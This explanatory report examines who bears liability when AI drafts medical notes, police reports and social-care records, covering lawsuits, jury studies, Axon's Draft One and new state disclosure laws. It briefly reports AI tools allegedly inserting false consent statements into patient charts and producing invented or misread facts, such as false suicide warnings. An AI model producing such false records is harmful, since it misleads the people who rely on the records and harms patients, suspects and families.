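*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes Jose Saucedo's suit against the San Diego health system. Saucedo also alleges that patients' charts falsely stated that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented". According to the complaint, Sharp began using the scribe, made by Abridge, in April 2025 and may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, by the complaint's estimate. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent.

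These are all allegations from the complaint, including the statement that Sharp apologized and acknowledged the recording. Sharp told reporters it couldn't comment on pending litigation. In April 2026, EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as open. In late October, Shryock still called it a proposed class action, meaning no court had yet allowed Saucedo to represent the other patients. No court appears to have ruled on whether the consent statements were false.

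It is also unclear who or what put the statements there. De Marco reports the claim that Abridge's software inserted them automatically, while Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports that the clinic was accused of marking down consent instead of asking for it. Liability depends on which happened. If the language model made up the statements, the vendor has a faulty product. If the hospital had put them in a template, it chose to state something it couldn't know. If a clinician added them, the clinician made a false entry. A provenance record with the prompt template and the first draft would settle the question quickly.

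If the allegation is true, the sentence can't serve as evidence even for patients who did consent, because it appears in every chart regardless of what happened in the room. ArcaMax reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under California's penal code. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million, although this is only arithmetic on the plaintiff's own estimate.

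In April 2026, patients filed a proposed class action in federal court against two more Californian systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same scribe (*Class Complaint*, 2026). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Dayton Children's Hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the claims against it.

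The closest thing to a ruling concerns an AI notetaker for business meetings. According to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), a federal judge in California dismissed some claims against its maker in August but let others proceed, including claims about intercepting conversations in real time. At that stage, a judge only decides whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. Still, the decision suggests that hospitals can't count on courts to throw out such cases early.

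### How jurors judge a physician who disagreed with an AI

In a malpractice trial, much depends on how ordinary people react to the AI's role. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge two invented cases in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing something on a scan, bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other.

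Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were told how often the AI made mistakes. The table gives the share who sided with the patient in the three versions without error rates. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, highlights the 72.9% figure in its account of the study.

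| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When a radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of participants who found the radiologist at fault rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. It fell only slightly when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rate. That makes sense, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm isn't obviously careless if half of the AI's alarms are false.

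The same team later used nearly 300 mock jurors to test whether the order of work matters, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, once without the AI and once with it. Jurors sided with the patient significantly more often after the single reading. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability when the radiologist still misses something.

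The participants read short scenarios about scans, while a real jury hears witnesses and argues for days. The results probably apply best to hospitals that use a second AI to check notes. If the checker in the rash case had flagged "Not tender" as having no source and the physician had dismissed the flag, the patient's lawyer would show the jury that flag. A hospital would do better to measure and record the checker's false alarm rate than to avoid such evidence by not using a checker, because a physician who dismissed one correct flag among fifty false ones has a reasonable explanation. Physicians who write their own assessment before opening the AI draft might also get some of the benefit of the double reading, but nobody seems to have tested this.

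### How records change who pays

Almost every record that can prove care can also prove its absence:

| Recorded fact | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to signing | Eight minutes supports the physician's account of a careful review | Twenty seconds rules one out |
| Answers to questions about risky items | The physician confirmed the penicillin allergy | The physician confirmed an examination that never happened |
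| The AI's first draft | The software invented the sentence | The physician left it unchanged |
| The AI label on the letter | The dermatologist had a warning | The label shows no review |
| Results of the hospital's audits | The hospital looked for errors | The hospital knew about them |

According to Shryock, a one-click "note reviewed" statement increasingly counts as weak evidence of a real review. About 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco use a scribe, and no technical mechanism there confirms that a physician has read a note before signing it. A physician who did read a note carefully would have trouble proving it.

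An individual physician's main reason to want detailed logs is that, without them, a jury may assume the worst about careful and careless physicians alike. The benefit isn't certain. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* points out that there are no established standards for audit trails of AI-drafted notes. Each side can hire an expert to explain what the timestamps mean. Logs can also count against a hospital when they show that some of its physicians were less careful. Many states shield formal quality reviews from use in malpractice suits, so a hospital should ask its lawyers how to set up its audits before starting them.

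### The moral crumple zone

Signers may end up taking the blame for the whole system, a problem the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which blame fell on human operators who had limited control over what the automated parts of the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person nearest the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

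Much of this fits the physician who signs AI drafts. Physicians miss many of the errors in drafts they review, and a full day leaves no time to compare each draft with its source. The hospital chose the software and set the pace, and the vendor capped its liability. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes, no human would be fully attentive to the fiftieth. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of online discussions, found that clinicians treat the signature as the moment when the AI's mistake becomes theirs. One clinician observed that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading.

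The rash case is a weak example. The physician had made the phone call, knew that nobody had looked at the arm, and could have caught the error by reading one line. The argument is much stronger for omissions. If the scribe had left out the patient's new antibiotic, and the physician had read the whole note carefully that evening and still not noticed, blaming the physician would punish a normal lapse of memory.

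Defenders of the current rule reply that holding a named person responsible keeps standards up. Someone with a license at stake has a reason to read before signing, and the patient has someone to turn to. If responsibility were spread across a hospital, a vendor and the vendor's model supplier, each could blame the others. Sarah Matt, a physician who advises Medical Economics, accepts that many clinicians had no say in adopting the tool, but still holds them responsible for what they sign, just as they are when a resident writes the note.

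The comparison with a resident is helpful but limited. A supervising physician can learn which residents need watching, ask them why they wrote something, and refuse to sign until they fix it. An AI scribe can't explain where "Not tender" came from, and the way it writes notes may change overnight with an update.

There is also little evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes physicians more careful. In a 2020 JAMA review, Mello and colleagues examined 37 studies of malpractice liability and quality of care, most of which found no association. None concerned AI drafts. Naming a person is still worthwhile because somebody has to notice and fix errors, but that person doesn't have to pay for all of them.

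### Proposals to share liability

One common proposal divides liability by how independently the AI works. The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and colleagues would make developers liable for autonomous AI that people use as intended. Clinicians would remain liable when an AI only assists them and they can evaluate its output independently. This works well for an agent that renews prescriptions without human review. It doesn't protect a clinician who signs a scribe's draft, because a scribe counts as assistive. The rule also assumes that clinicians can evaluate the output. They can when the draft records a false examination, but often can't when it omits something.

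Another proposal would hold everyone involved liable together, regardless of who was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favors strict, more widely distributed liability of this kind. The injured patient would get paid faster and wouldn't have to find out whether the language model or the physician made the mistake. But if each party's share is fixed in advance, a physician who reads every note pays as much as one who reads none, and a vendor gains little by fixing its software.

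It seems better to divide the cost according to what each party could control, and the records make this possible. The vendor should initially bear most of the cost of a statement with no source in the recording. The physician should take on a large share if they could recognize the statement as false at a glance, like an examination during a phone call, or if they had confirmed it individually. The hospital should pay more if its schedule left no time to review, or if it had ignored earlier reports of the same error. For the rash note, all three would pay something, and the physician would pay a good deal. For the missing antibiotic, a physician who had read the whole note might pay nothing.

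A split like this needs evidence that most hospitals don't keep, and arguing over the shares could cost more than a small claim is worth. Physicians might also be tempted to read less if they expect the vendor to pay. A hospital and a vendor can still try it without a change in the law by writing the shares into their contract and agreeing in advance which logs they will use to decide them.

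## Police reports and social-care files

Police officers and social workers also sign records that an AI drafted. An error in one of these records can keep someone in jail or help persuade a court to remove a child from home. The people described are in a weaker position than patients. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, but a suspect may dispute most of the arresting officer's account, and only the officer writes the report.

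### From body-camera audio to a draft

The best-documented police tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the main US supplier of body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it produces a report:

1. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest.
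3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. A language model writes the narrative, normally 300 to 500 words long. The officer inserts it into the report editor or discards it.

By default, the software writes the draft in the first person, using "I" on the officer's behalf. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the draft contains a bracketed INSERT prompt. Officers can't submit the report until they have filled in or deleted every prompt.

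The model works only from the transcript, not the video. A raised fist gets into the draft only if somebody mentions it, so Axon advises officers to describe out loud what they see. This makes drafts more complete, but it also favors the officer's version. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the transcript contains evidence of resistance whether or not the person resisted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also worries that when suspects say "yeah" to show they are listening, a model could record it as agreement or even a confession.

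### What the officer certifies

Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement. In the default wording, the officer acknowledges the use of Draft One, confirms having read the text closely and corrected it where needed, and vouches for the result as "an accurate representation of my recollection". The officer also agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed. This statement is much more specific than the "signed by" line on most clinical notes. However, it refers to the officer's memory rather than the footage, and reading a fluent draft before signing may change what the officer remembers.

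An agency can switch on two further checks. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This resembles planting errors in clinical drafts, but an absurd sentence is far easier to spot than a wrong street name, so the check shows only that the officer skimmed the text. The other check requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around and filling in INSERT prompts both count as changes. The officer therefore has to alter even a perfect draft, and can meet the threshold without finding the errors in a faulty one.

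Some of the other settings matter more than they seem to:

- **Serious cases.** Draft One is off by default for felonies and for any incident with an arrest, but agencies can turn it on. The log shows if an officer was blocked and then changed the incident type to get a draft.
- **Access to the footage.** Officers in a newly created user role can generate a draft and read the transcript but can't watch the video until an administrator allows it. They could certify a report without being able to check it against the recording.
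- **Copying.** In agencies that paste drafts into another company's records system, officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature.

### What Draft One keeps

EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. Its main criticism was that nobody could tell afterward which parts of a report the AI had written. The software deleted the draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF argued that an officer caught in a false statement could blame the AI, and there would be no record to disprove it.

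The reports were also hard to find. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't list its Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 with a keyword search because it required reports to include a disclosure that mentioned the product, and that fixed sentence worked as a machine-readable label.

Axon said in a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it had built in safeguards to make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage". The log shows that an officer requested a draft and signed for it, but it does not show who wrote what, which is what EFF wanted to know.

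Axon has since changed the product. Its 2026 guide describes an agency-wide usage report for Draft One and a setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original AI draft. The setting is off by default. The software doesn't save the edited versions, but anyone with the first draft and the final report can compare them to see which words changed.

Draft One stores whether the officer added anything before it generated the draft, but not what they typed or dictated. If the saved first draft contains a false statement that isn't in the transcript, an investigator can't tell whether it came from the model or the officer. A provenance record would need to include the officer's notes as a source.

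### California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, as KVPR (2025) reported. It is now California Penal Code section 13663, and it has four main requirements:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text.
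- **Certification.** The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct".
- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report.

The audit trail doesn't have to show who edited the draft or when. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill to narrow this requirement before passing it. The law also doesn't make clear which draft an agency must keep when an officer discards one and generates another. If the agency must keep only the first, the draft the officer actually used could be lost.

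Under the same law, an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement. This seems fair, since the officer hasn't adopted the text yet. The rule probably also makes it harder for a defense lawyer to argue that a difference between the draft and the report shows the officer changed their story. The lawyer could still use the draft to show that a damaging phrase came from the software.

Utah's law came earlier and requires less. Senate Bill 180, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers any law enforcement record created with the help of generative AI, not only official reports. The record must contain a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. Agencies don't have to keep the draft or an audit trail.

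The difference between the two certifications could matter in court. An officer who reads a report carefully but misses an error has certified truthfully in Utah, because the officer did review the report, but in California has verified a false fact. The California wording gives officers a stronger reason to check, but it also requires them to vouch for things they may not know firsthand, such as what a witness said to a colleague.

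Neither statute sets a penalty for agencies that break these rules, and neither requires courts to exclude a report that lacks the disclosure. But Utah's requires each agency to warn employees that they can be disciplined for breaking its AI policy.

SB 524 seems to have influenced Axon's Draft One. EFF pointed out while the bill was pending that the product couldn't comply with it, and Axon's guide describes a new retention setting as support for legislation of this kind. A California agency still has to turn the setting on. If it keeps its reports longer than its videos, it also has to avoid a second option that deletes drafts along with the footage. Hospitals whose vendors have said that drafts can't be kept could cite this example.

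Utah's senators then backed a bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), that would have required each agency to publish which safeguards its AI tools offered, such as inserted errors or minimum edits, and whether officers could switch them off. The Senate passed it 28–0, but the House killed it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The information would have been useful because police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off transparency defaults, according to an investigation cited in Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*.

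### First experience

There is little evidence so far on whether either law has made reports more accurate, and no court appears to have interpreted them. In the best-known error, a draft report from Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog after the camera picked up a Disney film in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant there who learned from the error "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" and says the software saves six to eight hours a week.

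Other officers have found that such tools slow them down. Techdirt also quotes *Forbes* on emails from Lafayette, where police spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses. It got names and license plates wrong even when people had said them clearly, and one officer wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. The complaints come from one department, but a wrong license plate is more worrying than an obvious error like the frog, because a reader has no reason to doubt the plate.

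The most instructive ruling comes from Arizona, which neither statute covers. On October 29, 2026, a state trooper arrested a driver for driving under the influence. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that the trooper's statement described a car going over 100 miles an hour and drifting out of its lane, and a driver whose breath smelled of alcohol. The statement ended with a disclosure that a different product, Truleo, had helped generate it and that the facts came solely from the officer's account.

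Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, had to decide whether there was probable cause (enough evidence to justify the arrest). Fenzel was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the factual allegations, "in whole or in part", and ordered the driver's release. The driver then missed a court date on November 12. The case could still return to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

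Probable cause here depended on what the trooper personally saw and smelled. Courts have long accepted statements that somebody else helped to prepare, so one can reasonably object that it shouldn't matter who typed the words if the trooper vouched for them. But "smelled of alcohol" is as much a stock phrase in these reports as "not tender" is in a skin examination. Nothing suggests that the software made it up in this case, but the commissioner had no way to tell, because the disclosure covered the whole document and didn't identify anything that could be checked.

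California's rules might not have changed the outcome. They would have produced a firmer certification and a saved draft, but they don't require anyone to attach the draft to the report, and a court often makes this decision within a day or two of an arrest. The ruling also gives officers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since the driver went free after the trooper disclosed it and an officer who doesn't may avoid that result.

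Prosecutors have responded in different ways:

- **Maricopa County, Arizona.** Later in November, the county attorney's office sent police agencies an email about AI disclosures in their narratives, according to Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.
- **King County, Washington.** EFF quotes a memo in which prosecutors for the Seattle area refused to accept any narrative written with AI assistance, though they hoped the tools would become reliable enough.
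- **Santa Clara County, California.** Before the state law existed, the district attorney suggested that police disclose each use of Draft One.

A refusal like King County's is easy to understand, but it works only if police admit to using AI. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan using AI for this purpose.

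### AI transcription in social work

British councils employ social workers who assess whether a child is safe at home or what care a disabled adult needs. Their notes are used in later assessments, case conferences and sometimes court proceedings. Many social workers now use AI transcription tools, which work much like an AI scribe in a clinic. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use them.

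The main study is *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities, along with senior staff who had bought or evaluated the tools. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social-care law, says the interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

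Many social workers liked the tools and reported saving time on paperwork and having better relationships with the people they worked with. But the institute warned of a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

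Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she was so tired last winter she "could have died". The AI software summarizes this as suicidal thoughts, and the social worker signs the note. A doctor who read that line would probably ask her about it at the next appointment. But the people who read a child protection file may never have met her, and they could take the line as evidence that her child isn't safe. If she denies having had suicidal thoughts, they may think she is hiding something.

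Interviews can't show how often such errors occur, because workers can only report the ones they noticed. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the workers also disagreed about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

Checking properly takes longer than in most clinics because the conversations are longer. An hour-long home visit at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes about 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading only a 500-word summary takes about two minutes. If a council doesn't specify which it expects, some staff will read the transcript and others only the summary, and their signatures won't show which they read.

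Councils' policies seem uneven. Information for Practice reports inconsistent safeguards and no consensus on when the tools were appropriate, although social workers remained fully accountable for the results. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute described councils' approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since a worker with little training takes the blame for a tool the council picked.

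No British law appears to require a visible AI label on a social-care file. Because practice varies so much, a reader can't assume that an unlabeled assessment is a person's own writing. Social Work Today reports that the researchers want clear guidance on AI in statutory processes, the procedures councils must follow by law. Such guidance could start with the records that go to a court or a child protection conference, where a family has the most to lose.

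### What each could borrow

The table compares the two police laws with US hospital practice and British social care. The police columns show only what the laws require, and individual agencies may do more.

| | US hospital notes | California police reports | Utah police records | British social-care files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI label** | HL7 code in software that supports it; often nothing a reader can see | Fixed sentence, plus the name of each AI program used | Disclaimer, wording up to the agency | Varies by council |
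| **Named approver** | Clinician responsible for the entry | Officer who prepared the report | Author of the record | Social worker |
| **Meaning of signature** | Signer wrote the entry or is responsible for it, and it is accurate | Officer reviewed it and the facts are true and correct | Author read and reviewed it for accuracy | No common wording for AI drafts |
| **AI draft kept** | Hospital decides | Yes, as long as the report | Not required | Council decides |
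| **Access for the person described** | Broad right to see the record and request corrections | Mostly through disclosure in a criminal case | Mostly through disclosure in a criminal case | Right to request personal data and corrections, with exceptions |

Hospitals could adopt California's rule on first drafts almost unchanged. The state's fixed sentence is also worth copying for letters sent on paper or by fax. Draft One has an option to block certain incident types, and hospitals could similarly switch off AI drafting for entries such as consent discussions and suicide risk assessments.

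Police could learn from clinical provenance records, which can link part of an entry to its source. If the Arizona statement had linked the speed to a radar reading and the smell of alcohol to a note the trooper typed, the commissioner could have weighed the source of each claim. Police also have an advantage over most hospitals because they often keep the footage as evidence for years. A department could compare a random sample of reports with the video every month and publish the error rate. Few departments seem to do this, although courts and prosecutors keep asking how often the reports are wrong.

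Councils could adopt the certification and saved draft from California, and let people read their notes soon after a visit, as hospitals do. The mother in the example would spot the false line about suicidal thoughts at once. English social workers normally share their report with parents before a child protection conference, so that the parents can respond before anyone makes a decision. Councils should share the AI-drafted notes behind that report in the same way, though they would have to hold back details that could put a child at risk.

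Suspects rarely get a chance to correct a police report before a court relies on it. In the United States, prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favors the defendant, which could include an AI draft that contradicts the report. But the prosecutor may never open the draft, and so may never notice the contradiction. California already requires agencies to keep the first draft. It could also require them to send it to the defense with the report, because the defense has the strongest reason to read it.
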